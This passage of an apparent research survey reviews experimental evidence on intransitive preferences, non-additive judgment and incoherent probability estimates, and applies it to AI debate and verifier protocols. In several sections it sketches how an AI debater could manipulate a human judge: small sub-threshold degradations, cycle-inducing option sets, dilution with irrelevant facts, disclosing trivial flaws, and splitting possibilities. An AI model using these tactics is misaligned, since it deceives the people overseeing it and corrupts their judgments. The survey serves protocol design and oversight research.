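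The design was based on the paradox's prediction that people will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, but in all three sets the cycle ran in the opposite direction. In the most effective set, no student gave the predicted pattern in both rounds. A pilot study with 27 people, 19 of whom chose in a circle, had been enough to identify this set. So a debater would not need a correct theory of the judge to find a cycle.

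Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to separate preferences from noise. People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so slow choices are more likely to be errors. When someone compares *x* with *y* many times, let *G*(*x*, *t*) be the share of all these choices in which the person picks *x* within *t* seconds, and define *G*(*y*, *t*) in the same way. The data reveal a preference for *x* if

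*G*(*x*, *t*) ≥ *G*(*y*, *t*) at every *t*,

with strict inequality for some *t*. In other words, whatever the time limit, the person has picked *x* within it at least as often as *y*. If this reveals a cycle, no transitive model with noise can explain the data, as long as the noise averages zero and stronger preferences always produce faster choices.

They applied the test to two earlier experiments, with 60 and 30 participants, who had made hundreds of choices between gambles. In the smaller experiment, one participant preferred a 41% chance of $400 to a 38% chance of $425, and the 38% chance to a 35% chance of $450, but also preferred the 35% chance to the 41% chance. The participant made these choices 65%, 90% and 60% of the time, and the response times supported all three preferences. Among the possible cycles for which response times revealed every preference, people were intransitive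 in an average of 19% in the larger experiment and 14% in the smaller one. The most common pattern was to accept a series of small trades of money for probability, then reverse them all in one large trade.

The theorem assumes that choice frequencies and response times are known, but participants in the smaller experiment answered each question only 20 times. Someone with no preference would choose a given option at least 60% of the time in a quarter of such series. Some of the cycles may therefore come from sampling error, although the response-time condition makes this less likely. For many other possible cycles, the test could not determine the preferences.

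Cycles can also arise because how people value an option depends on the option it is paired with. Butler and Pogrebna report that Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie (2015) showed how people with transitive preferences could violate even the triangle inequality in this way, and found clear violations in an experiment. Each comparison is then reasonable given the options shown, but a verifier can't combine the comparisons into a ranking.

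### Why strong stochastic transitivity fails more often

Jörg Rieskamp, Jerome Busemeyer and Barbara Mellers concluded in a 2006 review that people rarely violate weak stochastic transitivity but often violate the strong form. If people choose A over B and B over C at least half the time, the weak form requires that they also choose A over C at least half the time. The strong form requires that they choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of the first two choices.

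The main reason is that similar options are easier to compare. Suppose report A⁺ is identical to report A except that its author has corrected one calculation. Report B uses a completely different method. Say that A⁺ is one point better than A in the judge's view, and A is one point better than B. The judge's comparison of A⁺ with A is precise, because everything else in the reports cancels out, so its error has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. Comparisons with B are difficult and have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors follow a normal curve, the probabilities are:

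| Comparison | Difference in points | Probability of choosing the better report |
|---|---|---|
| A⁺ over A | 1 | 98% |
| A over B | 1 | 58% |
| A⁺ over B | 2 | 66% |

The strong form requires at least 98% for the last comparison. The moderate form requires only 58%, so this judge satisfies it, and the majority answers form the correct ranking. But the Bradley–Terry model, which multiplies the odds along a chain, would predict from the first two comparisons that A⁺ beats B 98% of the time, so a verifier who relied on it would be far too confident.

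Similarity can also change how much weight people give to a difference. In a 1994 experiment with gambles, Mellers and Karen Biagini found that when two options were similar on one attribute, the difference on the other attribute counted for more. Tversky shows that the strong form holds in any model that scores each option separately and bases choice probabilities only on the difference between the scores. Such a model cannot account for either effect.

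Even people whose majority choices are perfectly ordered can violate the strong form. Tversky's eighth participant had no majority cycles, but that participant's choice frequencies violate the strong form in three of the ten possible triples of gambles. They don't violate the moderate form in any triple. With 20 answers per pair, these frequencies are too rough to prove anything about one person, though they illustrate how a judge can be reliable enough for ranking options but not for predicting choice percentages.

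### Differences too small to notice

In Tversky's example, the employer ignores small differences in intelligence and turns to experience. Without a second attribute, ignoring small differences doesn't cause cycles, but it can make indifference intransitive. R. Duncan Luce illustrated this in 1956 with 401 cups of coffee, the first with one cube of sugar and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. Someone who likes one cube and dislikes five prefers the first cup to the last, but is indifferent between neighbouring cups because they can't taste the difference.

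Luce called this structure a *semiorder*. A person prefers *x* to *y* only if *x* is better by more than a threshold ε:

*u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) + ε.

Preference is transitive under this rule, because two differences that each exceed ε add up to more than ε. Indifference is not transitive, because a judge who can't tell A from B or B from C may still see that A is better than C.

Anyone who controls the steps can exploit this. Suppose a judge notices differences in rigour only when they exceed 3 points. An AI system revises a report 30 times, removing one point of rigour each time, and after each revision asks whether the new version is at least as good as the previous one. The judge always says yes, but the final version is 30 points less rigorous than the original. If the system also makes the prose slightly clearer each time, the judge will prefer each new version, like the employer who takes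 the more experienced applicant. Comparing the final version with the original would reveal the decline.

Rankings are vulnerable in the same way. Suppose Alice claims to list 31 reports from best to worst, but each report is actually one point better than the one before it. If the verifier checks only neighbouring pairs, the judge will see no difference and Alice will pass all 30 checks. The binary search described earlier does much better because it compares reports that are far apart in the list. With a threshold of 3 points, every report except the middle one would fail its search.

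Forcing the judge to choose would solve the problem only with a very large number of answers. If the better of two neighbouring reports wins 51% of the time, the majority answers still form the correct ranking in the long run. But an 80% chance of detecting such a small majority at the usual 5% threshold would require about 15,000 independent answers. Weak stochastic transitivity may therefore hold, but collecting enough answers to find out which way the majority goes is impractical.

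### How often, and for which options?

The rate of violation depends heavily on the options. Tversky gave three sets of gambles to another 36 students, and 13 met his criterion for circular choice on the original set. When he doubled the differences in probability between neighbouring gambles, only six did. In Butler and Pogrebna's control set, about 6% of choice patterns were cyclic, all of them due to error under Birnbaum's model. When they changed the set most effective at producing cycles by raising the lowest prize of X to £5 and making Z pay £30 or £3, cycles fell from 119 out of 200 to 42.

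Transitivity at each moment is a good working assumption for unselected people and options that nobody has optimised to produce cycles. McCausland, Davis-Stober and Marley similarly found that a large majority of participants satisfied random utility models, which extend the mixture model to choices among more than two options. Weak stochastic transitivity, which a verifier needs to rely on majority answers, has somewhat less support. In the two experiments that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed, majority answers violated it in 21% and 15% of possible cycles, though both experiments were designed to study intransitivity and some of these violations are probably noise.

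The risk of cyclic preferences is greatest when each option is better on some attributes and worse on others, and none is clearly better overall. For such options, careful estimates of the share of people with truly cyclic preferences range from almost none to about half. If a protocol lets an AI system choose the comparisons, its designers should plan for the upper end of this range, because the system could test many sets of options on a model of the judge and keep only those most likely to produce cycles. Comparisons picked at random should produce far fewer cycles.

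Nearly all of this evidence concerns gambles, where people report what they want and no answer is wrong. Questions about research reports often have a correct answer, which might make judgments transitive more often if the judge can see it. But reports also have many attributes, and when a judge compares three or more attributes one at a time, Tversky's theorem guarantees transitivity only if equal differences always carry equal weight.

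## Is the judgment of a whole the sum of the judgments of its parts?

When people hear a tone in each ear, they judge the overall loudness almost as if they were adding the loudness of the two tones. When they judge people, products or evidence, they seem closer to averaging the features, and they often give one bad feature more weight than an equal average would. This matters for a verifier that would score a long report by adding up scores for its parts.

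### Loudness in two ears

In *Binaural Additivity of Loudness*, Levelt, Riemersma and Bunt (1972) played tones to two listeners through headphones. Each ear had six possible volumes, giving 36 combinations, and the listeners said which of two combinations was louder. If loudness is additive, their answers must satisfy double cancellation. Only 1.4% of the possible checks of this axiom failed, and most of those failures involved ties.

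This evidence is weaker than it looks. A full set of comparisons would have taken 2,592 judgments, so Levelt and colleagues collected 450 and filled in the rest by assuming that raising the volume in either ear always makes a combination louder. Gigerenzer and Strube (1983), in *Are There Limits to Binaural Additivity of Loudness?*, showed that the assumed comparisons alone pass all 252 checks that can be made with them, so the listeners' own answers had little chance of producing a failure.

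Gigerenzer and Strube then had 12 listeners adjust a tone until two combinations sounded equally loud. Additivity implies that adjusting directly should lead to the same volume as going through an intermediate tone, and that the order of two adjustments should not matter. At least one of these conditions failed in 33 of 48 cases, whereas chance alone would explain about five. Only one listener satisfied both conditions in every case. The gaps averaged only 0.4 to 2 decibels across listeners, but individual listeners erred in both directions. Gigerenzer and Strube suggest that loudness is additive only until the two ears differ by about 12 to 20 decibels, beyond which the louder tone suppresses the softer one.

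Later tests were more favourable to additivity. Luce and Steingrimsson (2005), in *Global Psychophysical Judgments of Intensity*, tested the Thomsen condition, a version of double cancellation for combinations that sound equally loud. Each of 12 listeners took two tests. The condition failed in five of the 24 tests, four of them in the first set of tones, so seven or eight listeners passed both. The smaller number of failures in the second set suggests that practice helps. About one failure in 24 would be expected by chance, so some listeners probably depart from exact additivity.

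Tones can also interfere with each other within one sound. Hubner and Ellermeier (1993), in *Additivity of loudness across critical bands*, found systematic departures from additivity when they combined tones of different pitch, and attributed them to the lower tone masking the higher one. So even in this favourable case, additivity holds only approximately and over a limited range.

### Averages instead of sums

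Norman Anderson, a psychologist who studied how people combine information, often asked them how much they would like a person described by a few adjectives. In his *averaging model*, each adjective *i* has a value *s*ᵢ and a weight *w*ᵢ, and people start from a neutral impression with value *s*₀ and weight *w*₀. The overall impression is

*R* = (*w*₀*s*₀ + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ) / (*w*₀ + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ).

Suppose liking runs from 1 to 9, the initial impression is 5, and all weights are equal. A person with one excellent trait, worth 9, gets (5 + 9)/2 = 7. Adding a mildly good trait, worth 6, lowers the impression to (5 + 9 + 6)/3 ≈ 6.7. An adding rule could not produce this fall, because the second trait is still better than neutral. If the second trait were also excellent, the impression would rise to about 7.7, so people who average can look as if they were adding when all the information is equally good.

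A mildly good trait that lowers a good impression can raise a bad one. Someone whose only known trait is worth 1 is rated 3, and adding the mild trait raises the rating to 4. This pattern, in which the same information helps one person and hurts another, violates the independence axiom, so rescaling the ratings can't make them additive. Experiments that vary the number of adjectives also favour averaging over adding. *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, a report on how people draw inferences, ranks averaging as one of the two best-supported findings about human judgment.

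If the number of items is fixed, however, averaging with constant weights is additive because the denominator never changes. A judge who averages would therefore pass a test of additivity on a form that always lists the same ten features. But if an AI system can decide how many points to include, it could raise a report's score with that judge by deleting a sound but unremarkable chapter.

Wording can also determine whether people add or average. In *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation*, people rated economic status from sets of incomes. They gave higher ratings to sets with higher sums when the incomes belonged to one person or family, but to sets with higher averages when the same incomes belonged to members of a group. If a protocol relies on adding, people should therefore be asked to judge a total, such as the total cost of a contract's flaws, rather than overall quality.

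### Irrelevant facts and broken saucers

Averaging would explain why irrelevant information weakens strong evidence, a pattern known as the *dilution effect*. In 1981, Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley reported that people drew strong conclusions about a student's grades when told that he studied 3 or 31 hours a week. When people also read irrelevant facts, such as how many plants he kept, their predictions were closer to the average.

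Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the experiment and measured the effect. They told people that the average grade was about 3.0. Those who knew only the student's study hours predicted a grade 0.575 points from the average. Those who also knew irrelevant facts, such as that he was cheerful or played tennis, predicted a grade 0.315 points from the average. At least 80% of the people in a separate pretest had rated each of these facts as useless for predicting grades.

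People who expected to explain their judgments in an interview did worse. Irrelevant facts moved their predictions from 0.62 points away from the average to 0.11. Real evidence pointing the other way brought them only slightly closer, to 0.075. In the averaging model, the irrelevant facts had more than four times the combined weight of the study hours and the initial impression. One participant took the student's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality. Making judges accountable may therefore backfire when an AI system controls what they read, because a debater who can't refute strong evidence could surround it with true but irrelevant facts.

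Dilution has other explanations. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of it to the conversational rule that people mention things because they are relevant. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that irrelevant details dilute a prediction when they make someone seem less typical of a category such as hard-working students. Details that make the person seem more typical can strengthen the prediction. If so, the direction of the effect depends on which details a debater picks, and a verifier could not correct for it with a fixed weight.

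Adding items to a set can lower the value people place on it, even when they could throw the extra items away. In 1998, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a set of dinnerware. Those who saw 24 intact pieces would pay $33 on average. Others saw the same 24 pieces plus 16 cups and saucers, nine of them broken, and would pay $23, although this set had seven more usable pieces. People who saw both sets would pay slightly more for the larger one. In 2002, the economist John List found a similar *less-is-better effect* in real bids for sports cards. Adding three inferior cards to a set of ten lowered the bids.

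People can also average bad events instead of adding them up. In *Choices and affective reactions to negative life events* (Seta, Haire and Seta, 2008), people reacted less negatively to a very bad event combined with a mildly bad one than to the very bad event alone. They also chose the combination when they had to pick one. An AI system might make a serious flaw look less serious by disclosing a few trivial ones.

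Some protocols that break a report into parts can work even if people average their judgments of the parts rather than add them. If the verifier knows the weights, an opponent can expose an inflated average by pointing to one inflated chapter score, as with a sum. But a chapter's weight may depend on what else the report contains.

### When one bad trait outweighs the rest

Even with a fixed number of items, the influence of one item can depend on another. In *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions* (Birnbaum, 1974), 300 students rated people described by two adjectives. If one adjective was very unfavourable, the other made much less difference. This interaction accounted for only 5% of the variance in average ratings, and rescaling the ratings could remove most of it. The students' judgments were therefore roughly additive by the standard of conjoint measurement, which uses only the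 order of the ratings.

Birnbaum suspected that rescaling would hide a real feature of their judgments. He asked another 195 students how much more they would like one person than another, on a scale where 5 means no difference. An additive judge should see the same difference between loyal and malicious whatever the second adjective is. The average answers were different:

| Comparison | Average answer | Distance from 5 |
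|---|---|---|
| Loyal and understanding versus malicious and understanding | 7.58 | 2.58 |
| Loyal and obnoxious versus malicious and obnoxious | 6.37 | 1.37 |

Loyalty mattered almost twice as much in an understanding person as in an obnoxious one. Across all such comparisons, 170 of the 195 students mostly showed the same interaction, and 12 mostly showed the opposite. The result holds however the students used the scale, as long as a higher number meant a larger difference.

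An additive formula may therefore rank people or reports well but be wrong about how much better one is than another. Such a formula is good enough for a protocol that only checks rankings, but a protocol that adds up improvements, or lets debaters argue over how many points to deduct for a flaw, also needs the differences to be right.

### Why linear formulas predict judges so well

This seems hard to reconcile with the success of linear models. Researchers have often recorded an expert's judgments of many cases, then fitted a formula that multiplies each feature of a case by a weight and adds up the results. In 2008, Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth combined such studies, covering 249 judgment tasks, and found an average correlation of about 0.8 between people's judgments and the predictions of the linear models fitted to them.

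The formula can even be more accurate than the expert. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinical psychologists used 11 test scores to predict whether 861 patients were neurotic or psychotic. For 26 of the psychologists, a linear model of their own judgments predicted the diagnosis better than they did. The usual explanation is that the formula keeps the expert's policy and removes the random error, much as self-correction removes a judge's exceptions to a rule.

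Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found a simpler explanation in 1974. They gave the test scores random weights, keeping only the direction of each effect, and these formulas did about as well as the models of the psychologists. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists, 0.31 for the models of them, 0.30 for random weights and 0.34 for equal weights. Very different weights often give similar totals. If two features are unrelated, a formula that counts the first twice as much as the second has a correlation of 0.80 with one that does the reverse. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of the weights a judge uses.

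A linear formula's good fit is also weak evidence about whether the judge adds. In an experiment by Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson, people learned to estimate the value of ellipses that varied in size, eccentricity and greyness. The experimenters calculated the values as *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, where *i*, *j* and *k* are the levels of the three features. Every term is an interaction, yet Dawes reports that a linear formula has a correlation of 0.97 with the true values.

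A linear formula can fit well here because, when all the levels are positive, raising any feature always raises the value, and a straight line captures most of that increase. Suppose each feature runs from 1 to 7 and all combinations are equally common. The best linear formula then adds 8 points for each step on any feature, and it explains 94% of the variance. It predicts that raising size from 1 to 7 adds 48 points. But the true increase is 12 points if the other two features are both at 1, and 84 if they are both at 7.

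The linear formula can also get rankings wrong. Here are the true values of two kinds of ellipse:

| Size and eccentricity | Greyness 1 | Greyness 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 15 | 63 |
| 3 and 4 | 19 | 61 |

The second kind is worth more when greyness is low, and the first when greyness is high. No additive formula can produce both rankings, because greyness would add the same amount to both ellipses. A verifier could not tell from the correlation of 0.97 that the ranking reverses.

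Paul Hoffman, who studied clinical judgment, called linear models *paramorphic*, meaning that they reproduce an expert's judgments without describing how the expert arrives at them. This doesn't matter for predicting the expert's judgment of an average case, but a protocol that gives an AI system some control over the cases needs a formula that also works on unusual ones.

### Preferential independence

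A judge satisfies *preferential independence* for a feature if their ranking of its levels never depends on the other features. This is the independence axiom of conjoint measurement, applied to one feature at a time. The ellipse formula satisfies preferential independence, although it isn't additive. According to Dawes, linear models work well when preferential independence holds and more of a feature is consistently better or consistently worse. He argues that experts are good at choosing and coding features so that both conditions hold, but bad at combining the features.

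Preferential independence can fail when one trait changes the meaning of another. Birnbaum's students generally preferred self-confident people to shy ones, but they liked someone self-confident and malicious less than someone shy and malicious. He suggests that the confident person seems more likely to act on the malice. Similarly, a confident tone is welcome in a research report that is right but harmful in one that is wrong. A form could avoid this by asking whether the report's confidence fits its evidence.

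The property is useful for checking single changes. If better methods always improve a report, a verifier knows which report the judge would prefer when two reports differ only in their methods. But most comparisons involve trade-offs. On a form with ten features, each rated on four levels, one report is at least as good as the other on every feature in only about 1.8% of randomly chosen pairs, so the verifier would still have to ask the judge about the other 98%.

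Extending independence to groups of features would settle more comparisons, but the extended property would no longer be much weaker than additivity. *Foundations of Measurement* shows that with three or more features, independence for every group implies an additive scale, given technical axioms such as solvability. In the ellipse example, independence fails for the pair of size and eccentricity, because the ranking of their combinations depends on greyness.

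### Few interactions or a short rule

Judgments that are not additive may still be simple. Describing a judge takes 31 numbers if it is additive, 436 if every pair of features on the same form can interact in any way, and more than a million if the judge is arbitrary. A judge with only pairwise interactions would resemble the low-degree oracles for which efficient protocols already exist.

Birnbaum's results give some support to the idea that a small correction is enough. For two adjectives, he considered a *range model*, in which the impression depends on the average value and on the difference between the two values. If the worse adjective is worth *a*, the better one is worth *b*, and the difference lowers the impression by a fraction ω, then

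*R* = (*a* + *b*)/2 − ω(*b* − *a*) = (½ + ω)*a* + (½ − ω)*b*.

With ω = 0.2, the worse trait gets 70% of the weight and the better one 30%. Adding this one parameter explained about 80% of the variance in average ratings that constant-weight averaging had missed. In *Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972), people rated pairs of bad acts, such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbour's dog. A range model explained more than half of what additive models had missed in these ratings.

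These experiments combined only two items at a time, so they can't show whether three or more features interact. If the worst of ten features gets extra weight, the weight of each feature depends on the levels of all the others, and a formula limited to pairs of features will miss part of the pattern. In an extreme case, a judge who rejects any report with a feature at the lowest level would accept only about 5.6% of the descriptions on the form. A formula that rejects everything would then agree with the judge 94% of the time but be wrong about every report the judge accepts.

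Yet the judge's rule fits in one sentence, and a verifier who knew it could predict every answer. Methods such as the sum-check protocol need a short formula for the judge's answers, but that formula can contain many interactions. Birnbaum's one-number correction is better evidence that judgments follow short rules than that they involve few interactions. However, it describes average ratings, and a protocol would need a rule that holds for the particular judge and for the cases an AI system selects.

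## Do judgments of probability add up?

On average, the probabilities people give a claim and its negation add up to about 100%. But their probabilities for three or more separate possibilities usually add up to more than that. People also sometimes judge a detailed claim more likely than a vaguer one that must be true whenever the detailed one is.

If people's probability judgments roughly follow the rules of probability, a verifier could use some judgments to check or replace others. Suppose a report could be wrong because its data are bad (A) or because its analysis is bad (B). A judge can estimate the probability of A, of B, of both, and of at least one, but under the rules any three of these numbers determine the fourth. In prover-estimator debate, Alice already gains points when Bob's probabilities for a claim and its sub-claims contradict each other. A protocol could check a human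 judge's probabilities in the same way, without an answer key, or skip questions whose answers follow from earlier ones.

### Splitting up an event

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, told 52 expert physicians about a 67-year-old man admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, leaving hospital but dying within a year, living for one to ten years, or living more than ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which total 164%.

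The study was a test of *support theory*, which Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed to explain such totals. According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, from the evidence that the judge considers, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

*P*(A, B) = *s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B)].

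*Unpacking* a description, or listing the specific possibilities within it, usually increases its support. Suppose each of the four outcomes has a support of 1 when a question names it, but the other three together have a support of only 2 when the question leaves them unnamed. Each outcome then gets a probability of 1/3, and the four probabilities add up to 133%.

With only two possibilities, the formula makes the probabilities add up to exactly 1. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students about the same patient. Half judged the probability that he would survive his stay in hospital, and the other half the probability that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, or 99% in total. People therefore don't simply overrate whatever a question asks about.

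Telling people that their answers must add up to 100% does not remove the effect of unpacking. In another part of the study, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford gave probabilities for the possible causes of a woman's abdominal pain. Gastroenteritis got 31% when the list contained only gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", but 16% when the list named three more diagnoses. Whoever writes the list can roughly halve the probability that doctors give a diagnosis without offering any evidence against it.

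A verifier can't correct for this with a fixed discount, because unpacking can also make an event seem less likely. In six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011, *Unpacking Unpacking*) found that it often did, especially when people could easily think of the details anyway. They found that people had more trouble processing the longer description and took this difficulty as a sign that the event was unlikely.

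Even the finding that the probabilities of two complementary possibilities add up to 100% may depend on how people answer. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* (2000) argues that a numerical scale prompts people to divide 100 points between the two hypotheses, which draws their attention to the evidence for both. Idson, Krantz and colleagues also found exceptions in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, with some pairs of complementary probabilities adding up to more than 100% and others to less.

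### When more detail seems more likely

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more probable, but 85% of students chose it. This error is known as the *conjunction fallacy*. Other versions of the question made it less common:

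| Version | People | Share who rated or chose the longer description higher |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable description | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each description from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate them, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose one to bet on, for a $10 prize | 60 | 56% |
| Rate them, asked of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

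People may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, but that kind of misreading can't explain the results of a similar experiment with physicians. They ranked how likely a woman with a blood clot in her lung was to have various symptoms, and most ranked "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above "partial paralysis". Across five such problems, an average of 91% made this error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the physicians how they had understood the question, 60 said they had assumed the patient could have other symptoms besides those named.

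Real money did not prevent the error either. Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students $25 if a sequence of their choice appeared when a die with four green faces and two red ones was rolled 20 times. Sixty-five percent bet on green-red-green-red-red-red instead of red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can't appear without it.

These problems were designed to produce the conjunction fallacy, which is rare for many other conjunctions. It is most common when one part is unlikely and the other is likely, so a debater could make a doubtful claim more convincing by adding a plausible detail.

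### How noise could produce systematic error

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people do follow probability theory, but with an unreliable memory. Suppose someone estimates how often it is windy in Ireland by recalling a number of days and counting the windy ones. They misread each day with probability *d*, taking a windy day for a calm one or a calm day for a windy one. If the true share of windy days in memory is *P*, the expected estimate is

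(1 − *d*)*P* + *d*(1 − *P*) = (1 − 2*d*)*P* + *d*.

With *d* = 0.1, a probability of 90% becomes 82% on average, and 5% becomes 14%. Random misreading therefore shifts estimates systematically toward 50%. Averaging a thousand answers would not remove this error, because the average would still be about 82% when the probability is 90%.

The error cancels in some combinations of estimates but not in others:

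- For a claim and its negation, the expected total is (1 − 2*d*)(*P* + 1 − *P*) + 2*d* = 1.
- For three possibilities of which exactly one is true, it is (1 − 2*d*)(*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃) + 3*d* = 1 + *d*. For *n* possibilities, it is 1 + (*n* − 2)*d*.
- For any two events, probability theory requires *P*(A) + *P*(B) − *P*(A and B) − *P*(A or B) = 0. The estimates have an expected total of (1 − 2*d*) × 0 + 2*d* − 2*d* = 0, so they satisfy this *addition identity* on average.

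The model also produces conjunction fallacies. If "A and B" is almost as probable as A, noisy estimates of the two will often be in the wrong order. But this can happen at most half the time, well below the 85% rate in the Linda problem. Costello and Watts attribute the highest rates to other features of those experiments, and note that better-controlled studies generally find rates of about 50% or less.

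Noise alone does not easily explain the physicians' total of 164%. In this model, even an impossible event gets an average estimate of *d*, so no average can be lower than *d*. The physicians' average estimate for dying in hospital was 14%, so *d* is at most about 0.14 and the four outcomes should total at most 128%. The 95% confidence interval for the actual total starts at 134%. Only about 13 physicians judged each outcome, so this is not conclusive, but it suggests that unpacking raises the total beyond any effect of noise.

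### Testing the identities

Costello and Watts asked 83 people about the weather in Ireland, including single events such as "cloudy" and combinations such as "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". Some people gave a probability and others the number of days out of 100. Over 996 sets of answers, the addition identity, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), averaged 0.66 points on the 100-point scale, very close to the zero that probability theory requires. Yet 49% of the answers about conjunctions committed the conjunction fallacy, rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone.

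In a second experiment, 66 students also judged combinations such as "cold and not windy". Some of the results, in points out of 100, were:

| Combination of estimates | Prediction | Average |
|---|---|---|
| *P*(A) + *P*(B) − *P*(A and B) − *P*(A or B) | 0 | −3.9 |
| *P*(A) + *P*(B and not A) − *P*(B) − *P*(A and not B) | 0 | 3.8 |
| *P*(A and B) + *P*(A and not B) − *P*(A) | *d* | 26.5 |
| *P*(A and not B) + *P*(B and not A) + *P*(A and B) − *P*(A or B) | 2*d* | 48.7 |

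The model fits the last two rows well. Three other combinations predicted to equal *d* averaged between 22.5 and 26.2 points, and another predicted to equal 2*d* averaged 52.7. These are also large violations of additivity. Splitting "cold" into "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy" would typically add about 26 points to its probability.

The evidence for the first two rows is weaker. Costello and Watts combine them into an average of −0.01, but only because two errors in opposite directions nearly cancel. If all the answers were independent, each row's average would be more than three standard errors from zero.

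Averaging can also make the errors cancel, although Costello and Watts say they could cancel only if people's judgments embody the rules of probability. Suppose a judge estimates "A and B" by averaging *P*(A) and *P*(B), with 70% of the weight on the less likely event and 30% on the more likely one, and reverses the weights for "A or B". The two estimates then add up to *P*(A) + *P*(B), so the addition identity holds exactly. But this judge would commit the conjunction fallacy almost every time, and people don't. Averaging also doesn't explain why the excesses in the other combinations are so similar.

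### Small samples instead of noise

Any process that moves estimates toward 50% in proportion to their distance from it would pass the same tests. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose one that does not involve misreading. A person remembers or imagines *N* cases, and the event happens in *S* of them. Reporting *S*/*N* would be rash when *N* is small, because someone who has seen a single successful throw would conclude that throws always succeed. The person therefore reports

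(*S* + β) / (*N* + 2β),

where β reflects how strongly they expect probabilities to be moderate before considering any cases. With β = 1, one success in one case gives an estimate of 2/3. The average estimate is the same as in the noise model if *d* = β/(*N* + 2β), so the two models make identical predictions for every combination in the table. An excess of 25 points corresponds to β = 1 and only two imagined cases.

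The models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the probability that an icy day is also frosty. In the noise model, the judge looks through all remembered days and may misread both the ice and the frost. In the Bayesian sampler, the judge imagines only icy days and treats the question like any other. As a result, some identities involving conditional probabilities should always average zero in the noise model, but not in the Bayesian sampler if the two events are closely related.

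Zhu and colleagues tested four of these identities with 59 people, using one pair of rare descriptions of English weather ("icy" and "frosty") and one pair of common ones ("normal" and "typical"). Seven of the eight results differed from zero in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicts. The Bayesian sampler also best fit the average answers of 40 participants, while the noise model best fit those of 18. In a second experiment, with 84 people and less closely related events, the identities did not distinguish between the models, but the Bayesian sampler again best fit more people's averages.

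The results for individual answers were less clear. The Bayesian sampler fit them better when the researchers assumed that people imagined few cases, but in the second experiment the noise model did better once they allowed for 24 or more cases. Zhu and colleagues say that a noise model with a different account of conditional probability could match all the Bayesian sampler's average predictions. For a verifier that uses only averages, it matters little which explanation is right.

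Both models needed an extra assumption to explain why conjunction fallacies sometimes occur more than half the time. The noise model now assumes that people misread combinations of events more often than single events, and the Bayesian sampler now assumes that they imagine fewer cases of combinations. Crupi and Tentori (2016) criticise the noise model's account of the fallacy. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes judge C to be more likely than B if A is true, but "A and B" to be more likely than "A and C". Their model, the Bayesian sampler, cannot produce this reversal.

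*Surprising rationality in probability judgment* (Costello, Watts and Fisher, 2018) used four experiments to compare the noise model with a quantum probability model designed partly to explain why the order of questions matters. According to Zhu and colleagues, the noise model matched people's answers better.

### One judge and one question

Identities that hold on average are weak tests of a single judge. In the first weather experiment, deviations from the addition identity had a standard deviation of 27.1 points. If they follow a normal curve, one person's four answers about one pair of events miss the identity by more than ten points about 71% of the time. In the noise model, a spread this wide means that people recall only about ten days for each question. A single violation is therefore not a sign that a judge is careless or dishonest. Even if the errors were independent, a verifier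 would need about 113 sets of four answers to be 95% sure that their average was within five points of the true average.

The average can also be wrong for particular events. If people misread combinations with a probability that is higher by Δ, the addition identity has an expected value of

2Δ[*P*(A) + *P*(B) − 1].

This is zero only when the two probabilities add up to 1. If Δ = 0.05 and each event has a probability of 10%, it is −8 points. Such errors can cancel over a broad mix of events, but not if a debater chooses only rare ones. Zhu and colleagues accept that an adversary can exploit people whose probabilities are inconsistent, though they think small inconsistencies may do little harm in ordinary life.

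A protocol that adds up the probabilities of separate possibilities would be especially easy to exploit, since a debater could raise the total by splitting one possibility into several. Asking about a claim and its negation is safer. The judge could estimate how likely a report's data are to be sound, and then how likely its analysis is to be sound if the data are. Under both models, the answers for each question and its negation add up to 100% on average, however many steps there are. But the answers are too close to 50%. If both probabilities are really 90%, the chance that the report is sound is 81%. A judge who follows the Bayesian sampler with *d* = 0.1 would answer 82% to each question on average, and multiplying those answers gives only 67%.

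## Does a judgment depend only on the thing judged?

People often judge the same item differently depending on the other items they see, the kind of answer they have to give, and the questions they have just answered. Experimenters have shifted these judgments by more than 20 percentage points without changing the item. Debaters influence many of these circumstances, so they could try to choose the ones that favour them.

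### An option that almost nobody picks

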